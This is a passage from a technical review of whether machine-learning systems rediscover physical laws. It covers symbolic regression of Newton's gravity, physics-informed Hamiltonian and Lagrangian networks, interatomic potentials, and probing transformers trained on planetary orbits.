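Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, applied the same method to the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. They took positions and velocities at half-hour intervals from NASA's HORIZONS service, using 30 years of data for training and three for validation. HORIZONS calculates these positions from orbit models that astronomers fit to observations, and the models already include gravity. The data are therefore more realistic than a toy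 simulation's, but much cleaner and more complete than Newton's.

The network received the displacement between each pair of bodies and had to predict their accelerations. It had one adjustable number for each body. The designers built in Newton's second law by dividing the total force on a body by its number to get the acceleration, and his third law by making the two forces within each pair equal and opposite. They encouraged the network to treat all directions alike by randomly rotating the whole solar system during training.

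PySR then looked for a formula for the learned force, with only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in its library. The researchers had added the distance r between the bodies as an extra input, so PySR did not have to construct it from the coordinates. Out of more than a hundred million formulas, the one with the best balance of accuracy and length was

**F** = −G M₁M₂ **r** / r³

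where **r** is the displacement and G is a fitted constant close to the true one. This is Newton's law of gravity, in which the force falls with the square of the distance.

The adjustable numbers turned out to be the masses of the bodies relative to the Sun, with an average error of 9.1 per cent. When the researchers replaced the neural network with the formula and refitted the masses, the error fell to 1.6 per cent. The remaining errors were mostly in bodies that hardly affect the others. Mercury and Venus, for example, have no moons, and a body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration under gravity, so their orbits alone do not reveal their masses. With the refitted masses, the formula predicted the three validation years about as well as Newton's law with the true masses, while the network's predictions drifted from the true orbits after several months.

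The recovery of the masses is less surprising than it appears, because the designers had imposed Newton's second and third laws. Under those laws, two bodies exert equal and opposite forces on each other, so the accelerations they cause in each other are inversely proportional to their masses. A number that gave the right accelerations therefore more or less had to be the mass.

Lemos and colleagues did not build in the product of the masses or the inverse-square dependence on distance. The network could have represented a force that fell as 1/r or 1/r³. Its success is decent evidence that a learner built to model forces between pairs of bodies will find this law, but it says little about whether a learner without that built-in structure would arrive at forces at all. Lemos and colleagues stress that the discovery was possible only because of these assumptions. Transformers trained on simulated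 orbits start with fewer assumptions.

### How often the programs find the right formula

Successful rediscoveries can make symbolic regression look more reliable than it is, because researchers choose which examples to present. Benchmarks test many programs on many formulas. In the most recent ones, even the best programs usually fail to recover the exact law, not counting those that use a language model to propose formulas.

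Kahlmeyer and colleagues generated 1,000 formulas and released only data points from them. They counted a formula as recovered if it was correct up to an added constant or an overall factor. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared 15 programs on 50 problems in *SymbolicArena*, with three hours per run. They scored accuracy on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 100, and separately scored how closely each formula matched the true one. For the match, an equivalent formula gets 100 and a partly correct one gets at most 50, so the figures in the last column are not percentages of laws recovered.

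| Program | Secret formulas recovered (June 2026) | Accuracy outside the training range (September 2026) | Match with the true formula (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PySR | 29% | 66.3 | 44.6 |
| gplearn | 5% | 25.0 | 28.3 |
| Operon | 0% | 30.6 | 25.1 |
| E2E, a pre-trained transformer | 0% | 42.4 | 30.0 |
| iMCTS | not tested | 73.4 | 42.2 |
| FePySR | not tested | 55.5 | 48.1 |

The most accurate program, iMCTS, ranked only fourth at matching the true formula. Both benchmarks mostly used the programs' default or recommended settings, so careful tuning might change the rankings. PySR's main difficulty is with long formulas. It recovered nearly all the Feynman formulas with one to three operators, but almost none with more than 13.

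Kahlmeyer and colleagues also measured how many parts each answer shared with the true formula. A straight-line fit scored 0.25, higher than Operon (0.13) and E2E (0.17), because those programs added so many terms that did not belong.

Historical data are even harder. In *Call for Action* (2025), Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues ran 25 programs 30 times on each of 24 datasets, and no program was best on all of them. Twelve of the datasets came from astronomy and physics, and several of those contained the original measurements. By the researchers' count, the programs recovered only one first-principles equation, Henrietta Leavitt's relation between the brightness of certain pulsating stars and their pulsation period.

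On Kepler's data for six planets, the formula nearest to the accepted law in accuracy and length was

P = 1.98 tanh(0.66D − 0.56) + 0.78,

which fitted with an R² of 1.00. The function tanh levels off at 1, so the formula implies that no planet, however distant, has a period above 2.76 in the units used. Kepler's law has no such limit.

BACON's two rules of thumb are enough to find the correct law, but the comparison is unfair to the newer programs. Before the search, Aldeia and colleagues rescaled every variable to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. P² is proportional to D³ only when both quantities are measured from a true zero, so the rescaled data no longer followed this simple law.

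## Physics built into network architectures

Lemos and colleagues built Newton's second and third laws into their network before training it on orbits. Other researchers have built in a conserved energy, the symmetries of space, or the assumption that bodies interact in pairs. These designs often predict better than ordinary networks. But if a network can represent only motions that obey a law, the fact that its predictions obey that law is not evidence that the data do.

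### Learning a Hamiltonian

Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, compared two networks that both take in a position q and a momentum p. The ordinary network outputs the two rates of change, dq/dt and dp/dt. The Hamiltonian network outputs a single number, H, and the program calculates the rates of change from its slopes:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

Training reduces the difference between these rates and the observed ones. Nobody tells the network what the energy is. But H cannot change along the motion that the network predicts, because

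dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)(dq/dt) + (∂H/∂p)(dp/dt) = (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0.

This is true of every function H, including one from an untrained network, so the data determine only which function the network conserves. Suppose the network computes H = q³ + p. Then dq/dt = 1 and dp/dt = −3q², so H changes at the rate 3q² − 3q² = 0. The predicted motion looks nothing like a spring's, yet it conserves H exactly, apart from rounding errors in the simulation.

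The table gives the errors on new data, in thousandths.

| Task | Rates of change, ordinary | Rates of change, Hamiltonian | Energy, ordinary | Energy, Hamiltonian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated spring | 37 | 36 | 170 | 0.38 |
| Simulated pendulum | 35 | 36 | 42 | 25 |
| Real pendulum | 2.2 | 6.0 | 390 | 14 |
| Two bodies under gravity | 0.030 | 0.0028 | 63 | 0.039 |
| Video of a pendulum | 17 | 18 | 9.3 | 0.15 |

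The real pendulum, whose data came from Schmidt and Lipson, had a little friction. The Hamiltonian network's error in fitting the pendulum's rates of change was nearly three times the ordinary network's. The Hamiltonian network also predicted a roughly constant energy while the real energy fell. Greydanus and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of the design.

### Learning a Lagrangian

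A Hamiltonian network needs the right momentum as an input, which is not always mass times velocity. Cranmer, Greydanus and colleagues (2020), in *Lagrangian Neural Networks*, avoid this by having the network output a Lagrangian, L, from position x and velocity v. For one coordinate, the program then calculates the acceleration as

a = (∂L/∂x − v ∂²L/∂x∂v) ÷ (∂²L/∂v²).

For the spring, L = ½mv² − ½kx² gives the correct acceleration, a = −kx/m. This design also guarantees a conserved quantity, v ∂L/∂v − L, which for the spring is the energy. On a simulated double pendulum, the Lagrangian network and an ordinary one predicted accelerations about equally well, but the error in energy was 0.4 per cent of the maximum potential energy with the Lagrangian network and 8 per cent with the ordinary one.

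The researchers also simulated a particle whose momentum is not proportional to its velocity. The Hamiltonian network failed when it received the velocity and succeeded when it received the correct momentum, while the Lagrangian network needed only the velocity. (They describe the particle as relativistic, but the Lagrangian they give contains the relativistic kinetic energy where special relativity has a different function. The comparison does not depend on this.)

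The Lagrangian is less unique than the Hamiltonian. Adding a term such as cxv, where c is any constant, changes L without changing the motion. Rayamajhi and Singal (2026), in *Lagrangian and Hamiltonian Neural Networks With a Dissipative System*, trained a Lagrangian network on an ordinary spring and found that it predicted the acceleration correctly from a function that was not kinetic minus potential energy. They could roughly match the learned function to the textbook one by adjusting terms of this kind by eye. So a network that must use a Lagrangian may still learn a different one from the one physicists use.

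### Pairs and symmetries

Graph networks, like the one that learned gravity from the solar system, build in pairwise interaction. In the simplest form, the force on body i is

Fᵢ = φ(i, 1) + φ(i, 2) + φ(i, 3) + …

with one term for each other body, and φ is a small network that is the same for every pair. Data from 31 bodies provide 465 examples of a single pairwise law, instead of one example of a law for 31 bodies. If the designers also require φ(i, j) = −φ(j, i), the network conserves total momentum before any training. More elaborate graph networks pass messages several times and can represent forces that depend on three or more bodies at once.

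In an *equivariant* network, rotating the input always rotates the output in the same way. For two atoms separated by a displacement **r**, one simple way to ensure this is to set the force to g(r)**r**, where the network learns the function g of the distance r. Rotating the pair rotates **r**, and the force rotates with it. A network can also calculate an energy from the distances between atoms, and the program can obtain the forces from the slopes of that energy. The predicted motion then conserves energy, momentum and angular momentum, whatever the network's weights.

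### Where designers can supply the answer

Architecture is only one of the ways in which people can steer a learner towards a familiar quantity.

| Entry point | Example |
|---|---|
| Choice of system | The simulated springs and pendulums had no friction |
| Measured variables | The Hamiltonian network received momentum as an input |
| Architecture | The network for the solar system made the two forces in each pair equal and opposite |
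| Loss | For the pendulum video, a penalty made one latent resemble the rate of change of the other |
| Function library | With a cosine on its list, a formula search can find the pendulum's exact energy |
| Selection among runs | Martini and colleagues reported the best of ten runs |
| Naming the result | Boyuan Chen's team checked its latents against angles, velocities and energies |

Small choices in the loss can matter a great deal. Bukowski and colleagues included energy labels in theirs. The loss in Schmidt and Lipson's program included a sign that, according to Hillar and Sommer, decided whether the program found Hamiltonians or Lagrangians. The last two entries are not strictly built-in priors, because they come after training, but they also favour familiar answers.

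Training data can also matter more than architecture. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the internal activations of 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. The activations of one model, which used the MACE architecture and was trained on small molecules, differed from those of nearly all the models trained on materials, including another MACE model with almost the same design.

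### Which part of a Hamiltonian network helps

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, separated four of the ways a Hamiltonian network differs from a simple predictor. The network predicts rates of change rather than the next state. In the usual versions, it has second-order structure, meaning that position changes only through velocity and forces act only on velocity. It conserves its learned energy. The motion it predicts is *symplectic*, which for a single position and momentum means that a cloud of starting states can change shape in phase space but not area.

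The test systems were simulated pendulums with several links, either rigid or springy. The researchers trained each kind of network from five random starts and tested it on predictions 20 times as long as those in training. The ordinary networks also predicted rates of change, so the comparison isolated the other three features.

Hamiltonian networks predicted the motion better than ordinary networks. But among networks with the same error in the predicted motion, Hamiltonian ones were no better at conserving the true energy. To test the symplectic property, the researchers penalized the ordinary network for violating it. Even at the best strength, the penalty hardly improved the predictions, and in some cases the more symplectic networks predicted worse.

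They then built dx/dt = v into the ordinary network and trained it to output only the acceleration. This removed most of the Hamiltonian network's advantage, and all of it for the springy pendulums. The Hamiltonian network stayed ahead for the rigid pendulums, which the researchers described by angles. Gruver and colleagues attribute this to the formula for energy being much simpler in angles than the formula for acceleration. On two further systems, a magnetic pendulum and a rotor, the ordinary network without this change beat both alternatives.

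The second-order network also kept working when energy was not conserved. The researchers trained the networks on 40,000 three-step clips of simulated robots with motors and ground contact, then tested them on 200 runs of 200 steps. The Hamiltonian network did worse than the ordinary one on every robot, and the second-order network did best. The most useful assumption was therefore that forces change velocities, which is much weaker than assuming that energy is conserved.

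The finding about energy is less secure. Gruver and colleagues prove that an ordinary network's energy error grows at most in proportion to time, and argue that a Hamiltonian network has no better guarantee, because small errors in the slopes of the energy function H can add up to large errors in H. But their proof assumes that the motion stays in a bounded region, which also limits how much the errors can add up. Suppose the learned and true slopes differ by less than δ everywhere in a region of width D, such as a disc. The learned and true changes in energy between any two points in the region then differ by less than δD. Since the learned energy stays constant along the predicted motion, the true energy drifts by less than δD, however long the prediction lasts.

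*A matched-integrator evaluation of Hamiltonian neural networks on pendulum and Kepler dynamics* (Kemunto, Gaba and Tewe, 2026) compared a Hamiltonian network with an ordinary one, using the same data, the same method for calculating trajectories and almost the same number of parameters (8,577 and 8,642). On a pendulum, the Hamiltonian network's energy error stopped growing before the end of the first swing. The ordinary network's energy error kept growing, and after 16 swings it was 42 times the Hamiltonian network's. The ordinary network's squared error in the predicted motion was only 15.8 times as large, or about 4 times after taking the square root, so better prediction of the motion does not fully explain the Hamiltonian network's better energy conservation.

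In Gruver and colleagues' tests, the energy error of both kinds of network grew steadily. Their pendulums were more complicated, and the predictions may have reached states where the learned slopes were inaccurate. Kemunto and colleagues did not test chaotic systems. They also gave neither network second-order structure, so their experiment does not contradict the finding that this structure explains most of the advantage in predicting the motion. With only eight training trajectories, the ordinary network's predictions were about twice as good as the Hamiltonian network's.

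In *Improving Hamiltonian Learning through Local Energy Decomposition*, Li, Yang and Allen-Blanchette (2026) agree that Hamiltonian structure does not ensure an accurate energy function, because networks tend to learn smooth functions and miss fine detail. They split the energy into terms for individual interactions and reused each term, which improved the slopes of the energy function H and the long-term predictions.

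Prior training on similar systems can also matter more than built-in structure. In *Identifying Physical Law of Hamiltonian Systems via Meta-Learning*, Lee, Yang and Seong (2021) gave networks 25 observations of a new system and ten training steps. Some of the networks had already been trained on 10,000 related systems, and these adjusted only their last layer to the new one.

| Mean squared error | Spring | Pendulum | Planet |
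|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian, unprepared | 82.3 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| Ordinary, prepared | 16.6 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Hamiltonian, prepared | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.33 |

Ten steps are very few for a network with no earlier training, so the first row understates what the Hamiltonian structure can do alone. Still, the structure helped a great deal once the network had been trained on other springs and pendulums.

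The advantage is harder to find in images. Botev, Jaegle and colleagues (2021), in *Which priors matter?*, tested Hamiltonian, Lagrangian and ordinary models on 17 sets of visual data and found that the physics-based ones did not significantly improve on standard methods. Two weaker assumptions, that time is continuous and that the motion can run backwards, helped models of every class.

### Forces that need not come from an energy

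Chemists and materials scientists now train networks at a much larger scale as *interatomic potentials*, which predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the force on each atom. A conservative model calculates the forces from how its predicted energy changes as the atoms move. A direct model predicts the forces separately, so it has to learn from examples to make them consistent with the energy. If the forces are inconsistent with the energy, atoms that move around a closed loop can return to their starting positions with more energy than before.

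Direct models are attractive because calculating forces from slopes takes two to three times as long, according to the review *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026). They also sometimes have lower errors on standard tests, perhaps because they can fit forces and energies independently. In 2025, *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction* reported that direct models held the best scores on three major benchmarks, but that energy drifted significantly in simulations that used them.

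*MatCalc* (2026) compared direct and conservative models trained on the same dataset, including both versions of a model called ORB. The direct models predicted formation energies as accurately as the conservative ones, but their errors in a material's resistance to compression were two to three times as large. The direct ORB model's error in thermal conductivity, measured on a logarithmic scale, was six times the conservative version's. When the direct version simulated silicon, the total energy rose by 0.0045 electronvolts per atom every picosecond, enough to warm the crystal by about 17 degrees each time. With the conservative version, the energy drifted by less than 0.0000001 electronvolts per atom every picosecond in the most precise calculations.

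So large direct models learn energy conservation only approximately. They are a limited test of whether a learner would discover energy, because their training data contained the energies and they had to learn only that the forces match those energies.

### Rotational symmetry as data grow

Unconstrained networks do better with rotations. Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, trained a potential with no built-in rotational symmetry. They rotated the atoms, turned the resulting predictions back, and measured how much these differed from the original predictions. The median ratio of this error to the total error was 10 per cent for energies and 31 per cent for directly predicted forces. Because the rotation error and the remaining error combine as squares, removing the rotation error at the 31 per cent ratio would lower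 the total by only about 5 per cent. Early in training, the force outputs hardly responded to rotation, but after about 20 passes through the data they quite suddenly began to turn with the atoms.

The researchers trained the network on randomly rotated copies of the data. This *augmentation* teaches the network that orientation doesn't matter, so people still supplied the symmetry. It is probably also one reason why networks learn rotational symmetry better than energy conservation, for which there is no equally simple way to make extra examples.

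Larger datasets do not necessarily make built-in symmetry redundant. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, found that augmentation could make up for the lack of built-in symmetry when data were scarce, given enough training, but that equivariant networks did better at every computing budget they tried. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) fitted the errors of several interatomic potentials with

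error = L∞ + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of data, and L∞ is the error that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Both exponents were larger for the equivariant models, so their advantage grew with scale. To see how much an exponent matters, suppose β is 0.5 for one model and 0.25 for another. A hundred times as much data would divide the last term by 10 for the first model but by only about 3 for the second. Brehmer and colleagues had found the opposite for α, on a different task.

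*Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) reports that unconstrained models run fast but often need more passes through the training data, because they have to learn the symmetries and conservation laws from it.

### What a true prior leaves to be learned

Every learner needs some prior, and a reasonable defence of these designs is that their priors are weak and true. For a system with one position and one momentum, an arbitrary law of motion consists of two functions, one for each rate of change. Requiring a Hamiltonian reduces these to one function, which can still take infinitely many forms. The function that Kemunto and colleagues' network learned for the pendulum differed from the true energy by about 0.01 per cent of its range. The designers built in the existence of a conserved function, but the network learned from the data how that function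 depends on the angle.

Some priors may also be facts about the world that a learner would discover anyway. Many potentials assume locality, meaning that atoms are affected mainly by their neighbours. *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Graph Priors* (2025) trained a network without this assumption. In the network's early layers, the weight that one atom's calculation gave to another fell sharply with distance, roughly as 1/r². These weights are not forces, but the result suggests that building in locality mostly saves the network from having to learn it.

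This defence is convincing for locality because a network without the prior learned something similar. It is weaker for exact energy conservation, which direct models have not learned.

### How to score a rediscovery

An ablation should remove one assumption at a time and keep the data, the number of parameters and the method of calculating trajectories the same. It should also test weaker assumptions in place of the original, such as the second-order structure that Gruver and colleagues used. If the familiar quantity appears only when the designers build it in, the match is mostly a result of their design.

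A second test is to apply the same method to systems that violate the prior. Suppose a program is tested on 100 frictionless springs and 100 damped ones, and reports a conserved energy for every spring. The likelihood ratio is 1, so its report is no evidence about whether a spring conserves energy. A Hamiltonian network judged by its own H would also have a ratio of 1. If another program reports a conserved energy for 90 of the frictionless springs and only 5 of the damped ones, the ratio is 18.

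An unconstrained network can provide such a test. If it outputs dq/dt = F and dp/dt = G, the motion has a Hamiltonian exactly when ∂F/∂q + ∂G/∂p = 0. For a spring with friction −bv, the sum is −b/m, so the network's derivatives can be used to check whether the system is losing energy. Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, use a similar idea in some of their 14 checks on 64 potentials. They move one atom slightly, measure the change in force on another, then swap the two. The responses must match if the forces come from an energy. Conservative models pass automatically, as the researchers point out, so the check measures what a model learned in training only for direct models.

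Letting the network generate its own motion is an important part of these tests. Rayamajhi and Singal trained a Hamiltonian network on a damped spring, without giving it time as an input. The network matched the observed rates of change, and its H fell steadily along the recorded motion, like the real energy. However, it had not learned about friction, which a network of this design cannot represent. It could still fit the data well because the friction was at most about 2 per cent of the largest spring force, and H fell only because the researchers evaluated it on positions and momenta from the damped recording. If they had let the network generate its own motion, the spring's oscillations would never have died down.

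## What general-purpose transformers learn from planetary orbits

The networks in the last section had energy, symmetry or pairwise forces built into them. The *transformer*, the architecture behind most language models, has none of these. It predicts the next item, or token, in a sequence and can draw on any earlier token to do so. Two linked experiments that trained transformers on planetary orbits are among the best tests of which variables a network learns when people build in little physics.

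### Predicting orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated ten million solar systems with one to ten planets each. They recorded the planets' positions at intervals of a week or six months and divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 1.4% of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Each bin was a separate token. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position.

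The transformer's predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. Their squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than if it had simply guessed that the planet would stay where it was, and 100 steps ahead it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

The researchers compare this to the work of Kepler, who could predict the planets' positions from ellipses long before Newton explained the ellipses by a force. They wanted to know whether the transformer had also learned the force. The comparison is closer than they may have intended, because every path in the data was an ellipse. They left out the planets' pull on each other and generated the orbits by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at any time.

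### The inductive bias probe

An ordinary probe tests whether a known quantity is present in a network's activations. Vafa and colleagues instead tested how the network learns a new task. A small dataset leaves many answers open, so the network's answers on new inputs show which inputs it treats as similar. Their *inductive bias probe* has five steps:

1. Choose a candidate for the state. For Newtonian mechanics, this is the two masses and the planet's position and velocity relative to its star.
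2. Make 100 small datasets, each with 100 examples. In each dataset, the label is a different weighted sum of the state variables.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the transformer on each dataset, which means continuing its training briefly on the new task.
4. Give all the copies the same new inputs. For each pair of inputs, calculate the average over the copies of [output for the first − output for the second]².
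5. Do the same with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state, and compare the results.

If two planets in different solar systems have nearly the same state, every weighted sum of the state variables is nearly the same for both. A network that generalises from the state should therefore give them similar outputs in every copy. The transformer often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for similar ones.

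For puzzles with a finite number of states, the probe depends only on which inputs share a state, so a reparametrisation makes no difference. It can make a difference for orbits, because the labels there are weighted sums of masses, positions and velocities, which are complicated functions of an ellipse and the planet's place on it. A network that represented orbits as ellipses might encode each planet's exact position and velocity and still do badly on the probe with only 100 examples.

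Results from the board game Othello also suggest caution. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to predict legal moves and compared it with an untrained one. On the probe, the trained transformer was no better at treating identical boards alike (0.70 against 0.71, where 1 is perfect) and worse at distinguishing different boards (0.62 against 0.84). But when the researchers fine-tuned both to judge which player had more pieces, the trained one was right 96 per cent of the time and the untrained one 75 per cent. Training had evidently given the network useful information about the board that the probe did not detect.

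### Five formulas for gravity

Vafa and colleagues tested the transformer more directly by fine-tuning it to predict the gravitational force on a planet. They first gave it the true force at 1 per cent of the points on the orbits in our solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the size of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems, and used symbolic regression on each of five samples of its predictions to look for a formula that matched them. The correct formula is m₁m₂/r², up to a constant, where m₁ is the planet's mass, m₂ the star's mass and r the distance between them.

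| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. They call the samples galaxies, but each was 1,000 random points from the same test set, with predictions from the same network. So the network had no way to apply a different law to each. More likely, no short formula fitted its predictions, and the search returned a different bad fit each time. The second formula is practically a constant, because no simulated planet had more than a thousandth of the Sun's mass.

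The masses pose a further problem. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but its orbit reveals almost nothing about that mass, as with Mercury and Venus in Lemos and colleagues' experiment. To help, the researchers included two labelled points from each test system in the training data. Symbolic regression recovered the correct law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples, which shows that the search works. But the oracle had an easier task than the transformer because it received the masses as inputs.

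However, missing masses cannot fully explain the poor results. Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose orbits around their common centre of mass reveal both masses. The transformer still did poorly on the probe. The formula for its force predictions was m₁/eʳ, which at least grows with one of the masses and falls with distance.

They also gave a smaller test to three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the size at the others. The models weren't told that these numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor. The models had surely read Newton's law many times, so a learner can have a law available and still fail to use it to extrapolate. The orbit transformer's failure is therefore weaker evidence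 that it had learned nothing like a force.

### Repairing the coordinates

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) tried to find out what had gone wrong, starting with the bins. (Ziming Liu, the first author, also worked on the AI Poincaré programs.) A transformer represents each token by a list of numbers, here 768, which starts out random. Neighbouring bins are therefore initially as unrelated as distant ones, and the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

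It had learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the token representations in Vafa and colleagues' trained network, it recovered the coordinates with an R² of 0.86. Points on a circular orbit turned into four fuzzy clouds, one for each quarter of the circle. In smaller experiments with sine waves, the quality of the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins thus makes the unexplained part about 2.5 times as large unless the amount of data also grows.

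Liu and colleagues argue that the poor map prevents the network from learning gravity, since a network that cannot recover distances cannot calculate a force that depends on them. This conclusion seems too strong, because the probe tested only the representations that enter the first layer. The network's accurate predictions show that its later layers had much better information about position.

The obvious fix is to feed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins. Vafa and colleagues had tried this, but it worked less well. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to errors that build up as the network uses its own predictions as inputs, until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off to infinity. Adding random noise to the input positions during training made the network less sensitive to such errors. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better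 predictions than bins at every amount of data tested.

### Ellipses or forces

Even with this repair, the network did not represent forces precisely. Liu and colleagues then varied how many past positions it could use. Their simulated planets orbited a sun fixed at the origin, and each recording contained 100 positions spanning at least one full orbit. They fitted linear probes to every layer and reported the best R² for each quantity.

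| Memory | Force (its size and two components) | Ellipse (its two half-axes and a vector along its long axis) | Long predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | about 0.9 | less accurate |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | 0.998 | more accurate |

Liu and colleagues call the network with the short memory Newtonian and the one with the long memory Keplerian. As memory increased from 2 to 100, the network's description shifted steadily from Newtonian to Keplerian.

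The ellipse variables are also physics. The half-axes are the semi-major axis a, half the length of the ellipse, and the semi-minor axis b, half its width. The *Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector* points from the sun to the planet's closest approach, and its length gives the ellipse's eccentricity, which is 0 for a circle and approaches 1 for a very elongated ellipse. In the units of the simulation, for a planet of mass 1,

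energy = −1/(2a), angular momentum = b/√a, length of the vector = √(1 − b²/a²).

For an ellipse with a = 1 and b = 0.8, the energy is −0.5, the angular momentum is 0.8 and the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector has length 0.6. All of these stay constant as the planet moves, while the force on it changes. The long-memory network had therefore encoded the three independent conserved quantities of a planet's motion in a plane, although nobody had trained it to find conserved quantities. Both networks encoded real physical variables, and which ones they encoded depended on the length of their memory.

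The two networks differ more in the coordinates they use than in the information they have. Two exact positions a known time apart determine the planet's velocity, and hence its whole ellipse. The short-memory network therefore had enough information to calculate the ellipse, and the long-memory network had enough to calculate the force. A linear probe tests whether a quantity is a weighted sum of activations, which a reparametrisation can change.

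How much did the designers supply? With a memory of two, they came close to requiring forces. For short time steps,

next position ≈ 2 × present position − previous position + (time step)² × acceleration.

The first two terms are weighted sums of the inputs, so a network that predicts well from two positions mainly has to calculate the acceleration, which equals the force on a planet of mass 1. The researchers chose two positions because Newton's law is a second-order equation, so the design already included part of the law.

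The design did not require the long-memory network to use ellipses, since it could have ignored all but the last two positions. But a velocity calculated from only two positions is sensitive to small errors in them. If the positions are 0.2 time units apart and each is off by 0.01, the velocity is off by about 0.07, which is 7 per cent of a planet's speed on a circular orbit of radius 1. A network with a longer memory can average out such errors, and this is easiest for quantities that stay the same throughout the recording. The result therefore supports Wentworth's expectation that learners will use conserved quantities when they have to combine information from distant times. It is not a clean test, though, because the researchers generated the orbits by choosing the size, eccentricity and orientation of each ellipse at random, so the network encoded the quantities that people had varied,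 as SciNet did with the spring.

### Is the Newtonian network the right one?

Liu and colleagues argue that accurate prediction is necessary but not sufficient for a true model of the world, which should also contain the simple mechanism that generates the data. They regard the Keplerian network as a curve-fitter and speculate that only a mechanistic model can generalize to situations very different from its training data. The abstract of the conference version of *From Kepler to Newton* calls the Newtonian model "veridical".

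The best argument for this view is that Newton's law covers far more cases. If a second star passes by, the planet's path is no longer a fixed ellipse, but the rule for calculating the force from each star stays the same. Newton's law also explains why the orbits are ellipses. But astronomers still describe disturbed orbits as slowly changing ellipses, so the Keplerian variables remain useful outside the simplest case. For one planet and one sun, they are exact, because Newton's law implies a fixed ellipse with the timing that Kepler's laws prescribe.

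The Newtonian network is also less general than its name suggests, because every sun in Liu and colleagues' simulation had the same mass. Vafa and colleagues' stars had between 0.5 and 5 times the mass of our Sun. Predicting an orbit with Newton's law requires the star's mass, which has to be estimated from past observations, and two positions of a planet are not enough to do that. A network with a memory of two positions therefore could not have predicted those orbits accurately, whatever it had learned about forces, and would have needed at least a third position.

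In his blog post about the work, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu takes a softer view than the paper. He writes that "world models are not unique" and compares the Keplerian network to a person who can catch a ball without solving Newton's equations. He cannot rule out that humans in a parallel universe with the same physical laws would have developed a fundamentally different theory. He suggests steering networks towards Newton's theory by training them on more varied tasks, including chaotic systems, for which fitting simple curves does not work.

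This is a better reason to expect agreement on forces than the claim that forces are the true description. A learner that only has to predict one planet around one sun can do without forces, and an observer who only needs to know when the seasons will return might never need them. A single rule is more useful to a learner that must also predict moons, comets and triple stars, because it applies to all of them. If so, the variety of tasks would matter as much as the design of the network.

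### Does fine-tuning destroy what it measures?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment and reached a different conclusion about the original transformer. They left the trained network unchanged and trained a linear probe to predict the force from one of its deeper layers. On systems unlike those in training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. A linear probe on the raw inputs reached only 0.45, so much of the probe's accuracy came from the network's processing. When they fine-tuned the whole network instead, as Vafa and colleagues had, the correlation was 0.05.

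Internò and colleagues argue that fine-tuning damages the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. When they repeated the experiment, fine-tuning changed the weights of the deeper layers by about 10 per cent and made speed and distance harder to recover. One suspected cause is that every star in their fine-tuning data had the same mass. Vafa and colleagues' test on our own solar system also used a single star mass, but they describe a wide range of star masses for the test that led to the five formulas. Another difference is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Internò and colleagues list a rate five times as high as the one that worked best for Vafa and colleagues' force vectors, which may have made the damage worse.

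The successful probe did not recover Newton's law either. A formula search on its outputs gave, at best, 0.1/r² plus a sine term that depended on the distance and the star's mass. In Newton's law both masses multiply 1/r², but here neither did. The simplest candidate, 1/(1/r + 1.16), makes the force grow with distance. The network seems to have contained a good approximation to the force over the distances in its training data. This is compatible with Vafa and colleagues' main finding, because a network can contain a quantity without relying on it when learning a new task.

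### The limits of probing

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a probe requires people to know what to look for. They tested for forces and ellipses because physicists already had names for both. If the long-memory network also used some quantity that no physicist has defined, their probes would not have revealed it. The inductive bias probe has the same limitation, since the researcher must propose a state before testing for it. Probes can therefore show that a familiar variable is present, but they are poor at finding the alternatives that would count against observer-independence.

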